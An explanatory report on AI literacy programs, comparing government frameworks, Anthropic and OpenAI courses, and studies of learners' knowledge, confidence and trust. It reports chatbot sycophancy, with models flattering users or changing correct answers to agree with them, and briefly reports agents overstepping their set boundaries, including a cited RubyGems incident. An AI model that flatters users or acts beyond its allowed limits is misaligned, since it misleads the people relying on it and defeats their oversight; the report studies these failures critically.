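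The Labor Department doesn't mention sycophancy, and some of its advice could make the problem worse. It tells workers to keep using follow-up prompts until the results "meet the desired standard or purpose". That works well for the tone of an email. But suppose a manager wants a sales forecast to support opening a new store, and he keeps telling the chatbot that demand looks stronger than its forecast. A sycophantic model may raise the forecast until he is satisfied, and he will have followed the department's advice. The department does warn against "vague or misleading prompts", but it describes the danger as ambiguity, and the manager's prompts are clear.

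*The lesson of AI literacy class*, a New York Times report by Singer, describes a chatbot that challenges students' arguments. Scott Kern, who teaches US history at Washington Park High School in Newark, New Jersey, built it for his own classes. When a student told it that entrenched segregation caused the Chicago race riot of 1919, it replied that segregation had existed for decades and asked what had changed that year. The student said the questions pushed her argument further. Students who get used to this chatbot may still need to learn that the ones they use at home can accept their arguments much more readily.

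### When not to use AI

American educators increasingly agree that AI literacy includes knowing when not to use AI, according to *States and schools around the US are scrambling to develop AI literacy*, an Associated Press guide for reporters. The final AILit Framework also includes this skill. Rowe explains that "refusal or limitation can be a responsible and informed choice". In one lesson, a teacher names everyday tasks, and pupils walk to one of four corners to show whether each task should be done by AI alone, by a person with AI's help, or by a person alone, or that they are unsure. Pupils then defend their choice and can switch if a classmate persuades them.

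The four corners activity deals with opinions about AI, which can be too trusting or too distrustful. Another lesson tests those opinions against results. Teams decide which steps of making a product to give to the AI, then make one version with AI and one without, compare them, and change their plan. A team that gave the AI too little to do can discover this as easily as a team that gave it too much. A third lesson, on self-driving cars, is more one-sided, because pupils discuss when a human should override the car but the lesson doesn't cover when to leave it alone.

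"When not to use AI" can also mean different things. The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) quotes Pati Ruiz, an expert who worked on the framework, as saying that managing AI well starts with students "deciding if AI is truly needed". Students might decide against using it because it is unreliable at the task, or for reasons unrelated to wrong answers, such as when the task involves private information or the point of the exercise is to do the work themselves.

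The Newark class is mostly about protecting students' own thinking. Kern and a colleague, Mike Taubman, started it as an elective in February 2026 with 18 students, and they compare it to preparing for a driver's license. In the first session, students contrasted times they had passively scrolled through feeds with times they had chosen what to watch. One slide read, "Are you steering the technology or is it steering you?" In his history classes, Kern has students read and discuss the original documents before they open the chatbot, and he ends the chatbot session after a few minutes. He wants no AI when students are talking to each other or thinking a problem through for the first time.

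These rules would make sense even if chatbots never made mistakes, so they do little to help students notice them. One student, Adrian Farrell, said he had taken charge of AI when he asked a chatbot to check his math homework. He did decide to ask, but he would still have to judge whether its corrections were right, and if he simply accepted them he could change a correct answer to a wrong one. Choosing when to use AI and judging what it produces are separate skills, and the driving comparison suits the first better than the second.

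### The missing subject: frontier AI

Neither framework covers the risks of frontier AI, such as a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack or operators losing control of a system. The AILit Framework covers bias, energy use, copyright, privacy and disinformation at length. It also teaches pupils that people should understand, audit and regulate AI systems, and that it is sometimes impossible to explain how an algorithm reaches its results. The Labor Department's framework covers only risks that a worker might create, such as leaking confidential information, plagiarizing or impersonating someone.

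The Labor Department's decision to leave out the possible dangers of future models is reasonable, because an office worker who uses AI to summarize reports can judge the summaries without an opinion on how dangerous future models might be. The omission is harder to defend in the AILit Framework, which aims to prepare pupils as citizens and expects them to form views on regulation. A pupil who finishes all 19 competences will know that training a large model uses a lot of electricity, but may never hear why some researchers worry about what such a model could do.

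The Newark teachers come a little closer. Taubman wants students to consider what AI laws and norms their city and country should have. He and Kern also accept that a driver's license is an imperfect comparison, since cars have seat belts and airbags. They think students will struggle to make truly informed decisions about the risks of powerful AI systems until chatbots have similar safeguards.

### Britain, Finland and China

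Three of the largest programs rest on less specific outlines. Britain's skills agency, Skills England, has a benchmark for workplace AI training that covers technical skills, non-technical skills and responsible use. It is the standard for assessing the short courses on the government's AI Skills Hub, which come from industry. Interface recommends the benchmark as a source of content for people who have to use AI in their jobs, and thinks they should learn how their systems fail and how to verify output. That is Interface's own goal, though, and a heading such as "responsible use" could cover it or could mean little more than following company policy and protecting customer data.

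Interface recommends Finland's *Elements of AI* for a more basic level of training, at which everyone in an organization should understand that AI output can be wrong. The course is well suited to explaining what AI is, but it began in 2018, so its original lessons predate ChatGPT and the other chatbots whose mistakes most learners now have to judge. A general grasp of machine learning may help them understand why errors happen, but it is less likely to teach them that an obscure reference is riskier than a famous one.

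China's compulsory school lessons, which Interface describes as a system that progresses in stages, avoid the low completion rates of voluntary courses. But because they reach every pupil, a lesson that only makes children enthusiastic about AI, or only makes them wary of it, will do so on a very large scale.

### The European Union's duty on employers

The EU instead puts a legal duty on organizations. Article 4 of the AI Act applies to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them in their work, such as a bank that uses an AI tool to answer customers' questions. The Act defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that let people use AI in an informed way and recognize its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

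Under the original wording, which applied from February 2, 2025, these organizations had to do their best to bring their staff, and anyone else who operates AI on their behalf, such as contractors, up to a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. They had to consider people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the setting in which the AI is used, and the people it affects. So a hospital would need to do more than a shop that uses AI to write window signs. Neither the Act nor the European Commission defined "sufficient", and the Commission did not prescribe a curriculum, test or certificate.

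Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened this duty with effect from July 27, 2026. It requires organizations to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, considering the same factors as before. The old wording required an organization's best efforts to achieve a result, while the new wording is about the effort itself. If the bank gives its staff a suitable course and they learn very little, it can more easily argue under the new text that it has done its duty.

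Organizations that use high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, have stricter duties, which the amendment left in place. They must train the people who operate the systems and make sure humans can oversee them. Interface suggests these operators should learn to recognize malfunctions and know "when and how to intervene or override". This goal fits calibrated reliance better than a general instruction to be careful, because knowing when to intervene includes knowing when not to.

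### Does any program do what Article 4 requires?

Interface's brief has two versions, both dated August 25, 2026. In the downloadable version, Interface claims twice that nobody has published evidence of a program, public or private, that meets the requirements of Article 4. Interface has dropped that claim from the current web version, where it argues instead that validated tests would let organizations find out whether their training improves understanding.

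The web version appears to be a corrected version of the downloadable text. The downloadable text describes the softening of Article 4 as a provisional agreement, while the web version describes it as law. The web version also replaces the figure of over a million completions for *Elements of AI* with more than two million enrollments, which is a very different measure. Interface doesn't explain why it removed the claim about evidence, so the removal alone doesn't show that anyone had found a counterexample.

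The downloadable text gives three reasons for the lack of evidence. Companies train people to be productive, but someone who writes excellent prompts may still not notice when a model's output is misleading. Nobody accredits the courses, so providers can sell training that looks compliant without testing whether anyone learned from it. And there is no good way to measure AI literacy at work, because researchers designed the existing questionnaires and tests for students and the general public.

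These are good reasons to expect little evidence, but they don't prove that none exists. The review that Interface cites examined tests of AI literacy, not evaluations of courses, and the brief doesn't report a search for such evaluations. The original claim was also almost impossible to refute, because nobody had defined a "sufficient" level of literacy that a study could show a course had reached. The new wording sets a much lower standard, which an employer might meet by choosing a suitable course and recording the reasons for its choice. The narrower claim that workplaces lack a validated test appears in both versions and is better supported.

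## What AI companies' courses teach about AI's errors and limits

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, run free public courses. AI companies know more than any ministry or school about how their models fail, and they earn more when people use those models. The courses explain some kinds of error better than the government frameworks do, but they spend more time on getting results from a chatbot than on judging those results. Most of the outcomes the companies report concern enrollment and habits.

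### The main courses

Anthropic developed *AI Fluency*, a three-to-four-hour course, with professors Rick Dakan of Ringling College and Joseph Feller of University College Cork. It teaches four skills: Delegation (deciding which tasks to give to AI), Description (telling AI clearly what you want), Discernment (judging what it produces) and Diligence (taking responsibility for the result). The examples use Claude, but learners can use any chatbot. Anthropic's companion course, *AI Capabilities and Limitations*, takes about three and a half hours and explains why models make mistakes.

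OpenAI lists 14 courses in its Academy, most of them for people who build software or manage AI projects. The beginners' course, AI Foundations, takes 60 to 75 minutes. Learners pick a task they do every week and work through it in ChatGPT, according to Stanford University IT's catalogue entry, *AI Foundations*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers* is a five-hour course for schoolteachers. OpenAI also helped design a separate teacher course, which appears in Common Sense Media's *Explore AI in Education, on Your Terms*.

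### How much time goes to prompting and how much to judging

Anthropic's AI Fluency course, as updated in May 2026, has ten modules. Two cover prompting, one covers judging output, and one has learners practice both. If the shared module counts half toward each, roughly 25% of the course concerns prompting and 15% concerns judging output. Another module explains how models work and where they fail. If that module counts as preparation for judging output, the two shares are equal.

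The OpenAI teacher course focuses much more on productivity. Of its 48 readings, 25 are in the modules on prompting, classroom uses and tools such as image generation. The module on responsible use has seven readings, which also cover student privacy and openness about using AI.

The course also gives some advice on judging elsewhere, so seven readings is an undercount. *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers*, a blog post by mguhlin, an educator who took the course, lists its tips for improving results. The course advises teachers to use their professional judgment to find gaps in ChatGPT's first response, and to ask it to explain its reasoning or provide sources. It also advises them to ask for conflicting evidence when they use ChatGPT's web search, and to open the linked sources before any critical decision.

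Lessons on prompting also go out of date quickly. Anthropic says it now puts less weight on habits such as describing your audience, because its newest models ask for that information when they need it. Course time spent on prompting is therefore becoming harder to justify.

### What the courses teach about errors

| Does the company teach... | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| that AI makes errors, and why? | Yes, including where errors are most common | Yes, mostly in general terms |
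| how to check an answer? | Yes. "Verify in proportion to the stakes" | Yes. Check critical facts, open links, ask an expert |
| that chatbots tend to agree with the user? | In separate short videos | Not in its course descriptions or safe-use guide |
| when not to use AI? | Yes, in the lessons on Delegation | Partly. Learners practice "deciding what to delegate" |
| the limits of agents, which act by themselves? | Barely, in the beginners' course | Partly. Learners set boundaries and checkpoints |

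OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use of AI* (April 2026) explains errors and the need to check facts much as the U.S. Department of Labor does. It adds that users should consult a qualified expert before acting on legal, medical or financial advice. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* warns more specifically that ChatGPT can misunderstand a source it cites. A citation makes an answer look more reliable, and a reader who sees a real link may not open it.

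Anthropic comes closer to teaching people which answers to doubt. Its five-minute video, *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, explains that a model's knowledge is solid on common topics and thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche". The companion course also covers "where fabrication concentrates", according to Stanford University IT's *AI Capabilities and Limitations*. The student with ten references needs to know this so that she can look up the obscure ones first.

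"Verify in proportion to the stakes" is also good advice, but both companies' course outlines, like the government frameworks, leave out how often AI makes mistakes. Error rates would soon be out of date, but even a rough figure would help a learner who doesn't know whether to expect one mistake in five answers or one in a hundred.

Anthropic suggests that people might write the sensitive parts of a memo themselves and leave the summary slides to Claude, and it encourages them to keep practicing skills they care about. It describes a course for creative workers as beginning from "a deliberate starting point of no AI" and asking whether AI belongs in their work at all. As in the Newark classroom, most of these reasons for not using AI would apply even if AI never made mistakes.

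### One exercise in detail

The lesson on judging output in AI Fluency takes about 20 minutes. In the version from July 2025, Anthropic built it around an exercise called "Expert Discernment", which has five steps:

1. The learner returns to a subject she knows well and has already discussed with Claude.
2. She starts a new conversation and asks for three explanations of one part of it. A photographer might ask about depth of field, meaning how much of a picture is in focus.
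3. She judges the three explanations. She looks for factual errors and gaps in the reasoning, and considers whether Claude's tone and attention to her question helped.
4. She tells Claude which explanation is strongest and which is weakest, and why, and works with it on a better version.
5. She discusses with Claude what knowledge let her see the differences, and how someone without it might struggle.

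It makes sense to use a familiar subject because the learner can recognize mistakes without looking anything up. She may discover that a fluent explanation can be wrong, which she couldn't learn from the misspelled map in Charleston. But she is practicing on subjects where she needs the least help. Step 5 raises the problem of judging answers on unfamiliar subjects, but the exercise offers no method for doing so.

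The gap is serious because people who use Claude a lot find this hard. Anthropic interviewed 129 people who had registered for its courses and reported the results in September 2026. Among the 62 who named something that made checking difficult, the most common answer was a lack of expertise. Anthropic had expected it to be a lack of time. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to evaluate Claude's gardening advice.

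The exercise also has no answer key. A current model may well explain depth of field correctly three times, but the photographer still has to pick the weakest explanation and say what makes it "problematic", so she gets no practice at deciding that an answer is fine. An optional word association game in the course is more balanced. Learners point out Claude's questionable connections, but Anthropic also asks them to be "open to Claude spotting connections you might miss".

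Sycophancy could make step 4 misleading. Suppose a keen cook chooses roasting as her subject and reads in one explanation, correctly, that searing meat doesn't seal in the juices. She has always believed that it does, so she tells Claude this is an error. A sycophantic model might agree and write an "improved" version that includes the myth. She would finish with a worse explanation and more confidence in her judgment.

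### What the companies know about sycophancy

Anthropic has measured how often Claude behaves this way when people ask for personal guidance. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the analysis. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behavior in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

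These figures would be useful in a course. Someone who asks Claude whether she was right in a quarrel with her sister could learn that its agreement means less than usual on that subject. Hearing that chatbots flatter people would help her less, because it might also lead her to discount Claude's praise of a well-written cover letter.

Anthropic's beginners' course seems to give sycophancy little room. The limitations listed in the November 2025 version were outdated knowledge, hallucinations, limits on how much text a model can handle at once, and trouble with complex reasoning. No lesson in the August 2026 list is named after sycophancy either. Anthropic offers a separate video called *What is sycophancy in AI models?*, and its *How AI gets its character* explains that a model's agreeableness comes from its training. *Sycophancy and the Mirror* (Labourdette, 2026) describes a video on the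 subject by a member of Anthropic's safeguards team. Learners who take only the beginners' course could earn their certificate without seeing any of this material.

OpenAI has had a more public problem with sycophancy. Willison reproduces a reply in which an updated version of its model GPT-4o called a user's joke business idea, selling excrement on a stick, "absolutely brilliant". OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025. Yet neither its list of Academy courses nor its 2026 guide to safe use mentions sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* lists questions for AI companies, including how they informed users who had received dangerously sycophantic replies. A free course that millions of people can take would be an obvious place to start informing them.

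A first lesson can cover where sycophancy comes from. The Bullshit Machines, a free, independent online course about chatbots, explains in its first lesson that models go through a training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches them "what humans want to hear".

### What the courses teach about agents

An AI agent carries out a task by itself, for example by editing files, sending messages or buying things. Relying on an agent differs from relying on a chatbot because the agent may act before anyone has had a chance to review and reject its output. People therefore have to decide in advance what it may do and when it must stop and ask.

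OpenAI's 75-to-90-minute course on agents follows this logic. OpenAI says learners define the agent's task, boundaries and checkpoints, then review its results. This is sensible, but boundaries help only if the agent keeps to them, and OpenAI's own agents have sometimes overstepped theirs. Willison titled a September 2026 post about one case "OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems back in May" (RubyGems is a public library of software). The course description doesn't mention what to do when an agent ignores its instructions.

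Anthropic's main course treats "Agency" as one of three ways of working with AI but has no separate lesson on agents. The company gives its own staff more training. New employees learn how to manage what agents know and which mistakes AI tends to make, and Anthropic offers later programs on working in teams of people and agents.

### What the companies test and what they report

Each OpenAI Academy course ends with an optional test of 10 to 20 questions, drawn from a bank of 50. Learners who score at least 80% earn a badge, and those who fail can try again with a new selection of questions. OpenAI says the badges are "not certifications". Like any quiz, the test measures what learners know, not how they judge real AI output.

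A separate program, the OpenAI Certified app, is open by invitation to organizations that use ChatGPT. Some of its assessments use role-play, after which learners may receive a score and AI-generated feedback. The role-plays could test judgment if the scenarios mixed correct and incorrect AI output. Learners must also complete surveys before and after the course, which OpenAI could use to measure changes in confidence.

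The public figures provide little evidence of learning. The teacher course had 38,743 enrollments on the online course site Coursera, and 98% of learners liked it. AI Fluency had 7,061 enrollments there. OpenAI also offers organizations reports on how many of their people took part and finished.

For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January for 11 behaviors that it considers signs of skill, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users gave more detailed instructions but evaluated the result less. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Polished work may discourage scrutiny, but Anthropic notes that people may have checked it outside the chat,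 by testing the app or showing the document to a colleague.

The index counts how often people question Claude, but not whether they were right to. A user who challenges ten correct answers scores higher than one who accepts them. In *Getting Feedback from Claude*, media literacy educator Hobbs describes receiving a personal scorecard from Claude on the same 11 behaviors. People who try to raise such a score may become skeptical of everything Claude says.

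In its 2026 interviews, Anthropic found that 51% of participants checked Claude's work against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test or another person. But participants received their invitations when they registered for a course, so their answers don't show what the course taught them. Most of those who answered a survey used AI every day, and their habits were self-reported. They rated their confidence in knowing when to verify at 3.9 out of 5 and in judging whether output was correct at 3.7, but nobody tested whether that confidence was justified.

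### Are the courses marketing?

The critics in the previous sections mostly had governments in mind, but their objections apply at least as well to companies. Mia Travers-Hayward objected to teaching AI literacy in order to raise adoption, and an AI company profits directly from adoption. Princeton CITP's *Make America AI Ready*, a critique of another public AI course, argues for more teaching about surveillance, layoffs and "the concentration of power in the hands of a few large technology companies", partly to inform citizens of legitimate reasons to call for regulation. A company that might face such regulation has little reason to teach these subjects.

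Some of the companies' descriptions support the charge. In *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers*, OpenAI's announcement of its course, Pavco-Giaccia describes the aim as helping teachers move "from Curiosity to Confident AI Use". OpenAI promotes the Academy to businesses as a learning standard "grounded in the technology employees use every day", and learners need a ChatGPT account to enroll. Anthropic's courses are less tied to its product, and Stanford University IT's *AI Fluency* calls the main one "vendor-neutral". But Anthropic's video on knowledge gaps also covers "which product features fill the holes", and its article about its approach to teaching ends with a link to its sales team. The company also teaches the attitude that "today's AI is the worst AI you'll ever use", which is a reason for optimism about future models but doesn't help learners judge today's answers.

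A lesson can be both marketing and good advice. Teaching people to turn on web search before asking ChatGPT about recent events promotes a product feature and prevents errors. A more serious criticism is that companies choose which errors to teach. They can sell a remedy for outdated knowledge, while sycophancy and agents that don't follow instructions are faults in the product itself. The Academy descriptions fit this pattern. Anthropic's videos on sycophancy don't, although they aren't part of its main course.

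Defenders of company courses can argue that the people who build a model know the most about how it fails. OpenAI says its research and safety teams help shape the Academy and that lessons can change along with its models, so they need not go out of date as the first lessons of *Elements of AI* did. Anthropic's figures on sycophancy relied on conversations that few outsiders can access. This advantage is real, but it helps learners only if the companies put what they know into the lessons.

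The other part of the reply is that judgment comes from practice with the tools, and the interviews offer some support for this. Interviewees gave 18 detailed accounts of missing an error by Claude, and half of the people who gave them said it had changed how they work. Some now make Claude quote its source text before it gives a recommendation. Others approve each step of a long task instead of reviewing only the end result.

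These people learned because they found out that they had been wrong. A learner who works on her own weekly task may never find out. OpenAI described ChatGPT as "the tutor, the practice space, and the feedback loop" for an earlier version of AI Foundations that ran inside it. If she accepts a wrong answer from ChatGPT, she then relies on the same system to point out her mistake. It may be able to, but a teacher with an answer key would be more dependable.

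A fairly simple experiment could decide much of this dispute. Researchers could randomly assign people to a company course, an independent course of the same length, or no course. A few weeks later, everyone would judge the same mix of right and wrong AI answers on subjects they don't know well. If the company course made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the independent course did, its defenders would have a strong case. If it only made people accept more answers, the critics would have a strong case.

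The researchers could also show all participants the same answer, labeled as Claude's for half of them and as ChatGPT's for the other half. If people who had taken the Anthropic course trusted the answer more when it was labeled as Claude's, the course would have taught them brand loyalty.

Anthropic plans to test a tool that prompts Claude to suggest further checks, and to measure the tool's effect on organizations. These experiments will not test the courses. An outside team would need to write the questions for such a trial, because a company that writes both the lessons and the test can make almost any course look effective.

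## What courses do to knowledge, confidence and trust

Critics expect AI literacy courses to make people believers in AI. Checking this requires distinguishing four things a course can change. Tested knowledge is what a learner gets right on a quiz, and felt knowledge is how much she thinks she knows. Confidence is how sure she is that she can use AI well. Trust and enthusiasm are her attitudes toward AI itself, including whether she thinks it is reliable or good for the world and how keen she is to use it. A student can leave a workshop feeling far better informed without scoring higher on a quiz or thinking better of AI.

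### A one-day workshop in Australian schools

Day of AI Australia, a charity that gives schools free lessons on AI, runs one-day workshops for secondary pupils. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed pupils at three government schools in New South Wales, 205 before the workshop and 163 after. All pupils had lessons on how AI works and on its ethics, then either two lessons on safety and misinformation or one on careers, depending on the school's timetable.

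| What pupils rated | Effect size (r) | Chance that a pupil surveyed afterward gave a higher rating than one surveyed before |
|---|---|---|
| Their knowledge about AI | .445 | 75% |
| Their understanding of how AI is trained | .399 | 72% |
| Their understanding of AI bias and errors | .302 | 67% |
| Their confidence in using AI tools | .279 | 65% |
| Their interest in a career in AI | .189 | 60% |
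| Whether AI's effect on society will be positive | .094 (not significant) | Within about 4 points of 50% |

An r of 0 means no difference between the two groups, and researchers usually call .1 small, .3 medium and .5 large. The last column shows the same results by comparing a random pupil from each group, counting ties as half, so 50% means no difference.

Pupils' sense of how much they knew rose most, their confidence rose less, and their views on how AI will affect society barely changed. Interest in AI careers also rose, so the workshop may have made pupils somewhat more enthusiastic. But a pupil can want to work in AI without trusting it, perhaps because the technology worries her.

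In the only survey question with right and wrong answers, pupils had to pick out the products that use AI. The share who picked Netflix rose from 38.5% to 65.6%, and the share who picked Spotify rose from 60.5% to 76.7%. The shares who wrongly picked a calculator (28.8% to 30.1%) or a microwave hardly changed. This looks like a real gain in knowledge, because pupils hadn't just started picking every product. But the question only tested whether they knew which products use AI, and they didn't have to judge anything an AI had produced.

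The design also leaves other explanations open. The surveys were anonymous, so Bergh and colleagues couldn't compare each pupil's answers before and after. At one school, 35 pupils never handed in the second survey. If they were more bored than the rest, the average rating would have risen even if nobody had learned anything. The study had no comparison group, the charity's staff handed out the surveys, and two of the five authors work for the charity.

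### A semester of checking AI's work

A much longer course produced larger gains in confidence. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes 13 weekly classes of two hours and 40 minutes at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania. Students used chatbots and academic search tools to review research literature. For every use, they logged the prompt, how they checked the output and what errors they found.

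Students rated their confidence in detecting hallucinations at 2.88 out of 5 before the course and 4.08 after it. This 1.20-point gain was the largest among eight confidence ratings, and a statistical test on the 26 students who completed both surveys found it very unlikely to be due to chance. Two ratings classed as skills also rose, verifying AI output by one point and properly crediting AI's help by two, but these were also students' assessments of themselves. The course had no control group, and Gogovi, who designed it, describes the results as perceived gains.

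The students probably did get better at finding errors in AI's work, since they spent a 13-week semester practicing and came across invented citations in their own research topics. But the survey can't show how much better, and a good course could even lower confidence by showing students how hard it is to find errors. Gogovi considers this possibility for three research skills in which confidence rose less, including spotting a study's limitations, but thinks it more likely that students were already fairly confident in those skills, so their confidence had less room to rise.

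A course can also leave people confident in the wrong lesson. Gogovi's paper puts the rate of made-up bibliographic details at 30–50% when a chatbot cites from memory, and advises checking every such reference. Checking is safe whatever the rate, but a graduate who still believed the figure when using a much more accurate model would be sure of her judgment and too suspicious of the answers.

### Felt knowledge and tested knowledge

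Among new engineering students, how much they felt they knew about AI was almost unrelated to how much they actually knew, so surveys like these may be a poor substitute for testing knowledge. Das, Thompson and Bego (2026), in *Incoming Engineering Students’ GenAI Literacy*, surveyed 212 students at the University of Louisville in their first week of class. The students answered 11 multiple-choice questions, such as what to do next with an AI summary of a research paper (the right answer is to check it against the paper). They also rated themselves on ten statements, such as whether they can evaluate a tool's capabilities and limitations.

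The correlation between test scores and self-ratings was .07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was .01 for the statements about evaluating AI, which most resemble the hallucination question at Lehigh.

The test's reliability, meaning how consistently its questions rank the same students, was only .53 out of 1. Unreliable measures make correlations look smaller, but this can't explain the whole result. Given the reliability of the two measures, a perfect link between felt and tested knowledge would still have produced a correlation of about .64.

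Das and colleagues also found that students with more experience of generative AI were more confident (.68 against .60, on a scale from 0 to 1) but scored lower on the test (.55 against .60). They conclude that frequent use may build confidence without understanding. The finding on confidence is solid, but the one on knowledge is weaker, because the gap is about half a question out of 11 and at least one answer in the key is out of date. Students had to agree that AI is unlikely to summarize the latest financial trends accurately, because its data stops at a cutoff date. Many chatbots can now search the web, and regular users are the most likely to know this, so some experienced students may have lost marks for being better informed.

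None of these students had taken a university course on AI, so the study can't show whether teaching narrows the gap. It does show why feeling more knowledgeable is poor evidence of having learned more. Das and colleagues also cite a study by the developers of the original 20-question test, in which its scores predicted how well students did on tasks with AI better than self-ratings did. An organizer with five minutes for an evaluation would therefore learn more from a short quiz than from asking people how much they had learned.

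The same distinction changes the meaning of a widely reported finding that people with higher AI literacy judge their own performance less accurately. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to help them answer 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. On average, they got about 13 right but thought they had got 16.5. People working without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5. Those who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* quotes one of the researchers, Robin Welsch, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

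This study measured AI literacy with a questionnaire in which people rated themselves, so the result is about how much they felt they knew. Unsurprisingly, people who rate themselves highly on one thing do so on another. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the test, so believing they had done well with ChatGPT may have raised their opinion of their AI skills. The correlation was .21, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people, and Fernandes and colleagues advise caution about correlations this small. Two other parts of the questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use of AI, had no significant link with overestimation.

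Participants rated their confidence in each answer, and on average they were only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones (82 against 77 out of 100). None of the three parts predicted how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and people who felt they knew a lot about AI were no better at this than anyone else.

Much of the overestimation probably came from overrating ChatGPT. On its own, ChatGPT averaged under 14 of the 20 questions right, but participants guessed nearly 18. Anyone who expects it to do that well and follows its advice will expect a high score too. A course could have corrected this by telling participants the real average, but that figure would have gone out of date. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and the same guess about a current model would probably be close to the truth, even from people who had learned nothing.

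### Do people who know more want AI less?

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking about it, and found that people who knew less tended to be more receptive to AI. They had first asked an online sample of 301 people to guess how the two were related, and 64% expected people who know more to want to use AI more. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more.

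Most results instead linked lower AI knowledge to greater use of AI or willingness to use it. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and then considered four writing assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice. They rated how much of each they would leave to a chatbot, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Students who answered ten more questions correctly gave ratings about half a point lower on average. Among 401 adults in another study, those who scored lower reported using AI more often over the previous six months. The link remained after Tully and colleagues controlled for general knowledge, readiness to adopt new technology and the desire for independence.

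One explanation for why people who know less about AI are keener to use it is that it seems magical to them. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot writes a love poem may feel awe at it, which makes her want to use the chatbot. Knowing that the program works from patterns in text lessens that awe. In a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on AI literacy did find AI more magical. They were also keener on it, even though they thought it less capable and feared it more.

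The pattern also depended on the task. Among 1,006 people, low scorers were more willing than high scorers to give AI tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as emotion or humor, while high scorers were more willing to give it other tasks.

This matters for the critics' charge because "belief in AI" can mean thinking AI is capable or wanting to use it. People who knew more about AI thought it was more capable, but they were less eager to use it for the tasks that seem most human. We can't tell whether this was good judgment, because Tully and colleagues measured preferences and didn't check whether AI or a person would have done each task better.

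They add that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal, which would make literacy courses a poor way to sell it. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary for marketing classes, notes that stressing AI's "magic" can encourage adoption but may also lead consumers to overestimate what AI can do. By that logic, a company that explains how its chatbot goes wrong is giving up some sales, at least in the short run, which counts a little in favor of Anthropic's videos on knowledge gaps and sycophancy.

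But a correlation between knowledge and enthusiasm can't show what a course would do, because nobody gave these people a course. High scorers may differ from low scorers in ways that no course could teach. For example, a student who writes well may know more about AI and also have less need for a chatbot to write a poem. The influence could also run the other way, if people who are wary of AI read more about it. And someone who learned about AI over years may see it differently from someone who has just learned the same 25 facts.

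The Australian workshop is a rough check on the idea that explaining AI puts people off it. Of the 133 pupils who answered an open question, 64% said that learning how AI works or is trained was the most useful part, and interest in AI careers was higher after the workshop. This suggests that a lesson on how AI works need not make AI less appealing, but it doesn't refute Tully and colleagues, because choosing a career is different from letting a chatbot write an essay. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign people to such a lesson and then record how much they use AI and for what.

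### Trust before and after a course

A good test of whether courses raise trust would measure it before and after, both in a group that takes the course and in a group that doesn't. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) did part of this at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 took a two-hour workshop on how language models work, why they fail and how to evaluate their answers. Before and after the workshop, 74 pupils filled in a six-part questionnaire, which included trust, attitude toward AI and how useful they found it. The 40 pupils in the control group answered it only once.

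Trust showed no reliable change. The six scores together shifted slightly, but no single score changed significantly after the researchers corrected for testing six at once. Attitude and views on fairness and ethics came closest to significance, each rising by little more than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The questionnaire had not been formally validated for this age group, so it could have missed small changes. The control group was not measured a second time, so nobody can tell whether its pupils' trust also changed.

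Still, the workshop about AI's failures hardly changed pupils' reported trust in AI. This is evidence against both the fear that such lessons make children cynical and the hope that they make them suitably wary. But pupils who attended were more likely than the control group to reject a badly written prompt and to question an inadequate answer.

An earlier study of 63 middle-school students offers some support for the idea that enthusiasm about AI clouds judgment. Abdelghani and colleagues gave the students science problems to solve with ChatGPT. According to Clerc and colleagues' summary of the results, students with more positive attitudes toward AI were worse at telling a good prompt from one that left out important information. Students who viewed AI more critically tended to do better and to ask more follow-up questions.

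This is the most direct evidence that enthusiasm and poor judgment go together, but it is fragile. Clerc and colleagues, whose team included several of the same researchers, gave 116 pupils the same kind of problems and found no reliable link between questionnaire scores and behavior. The correlation between attitudes to AI and the quality of pupils' final answers was .01. Even if the link in the smaller study is real, enthusiasm may not have been the cause. Pupils who find science hard may both like ChatGPT more and struggle to see what a prompt is missing. Judging a prompt is also a different skill from judging an answer.

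Trust scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI*, surveyed 514 Danes in 2024. On the questions about trust, only 14% agreed that generative AI is reliable, but 41% agreed that it gives comprehensible information and 43% that it welcomes their engagement. A course that lets nervous beginners chat with a program for an hour could raise their average trust score without changing anyone's view of whether its answers are true.

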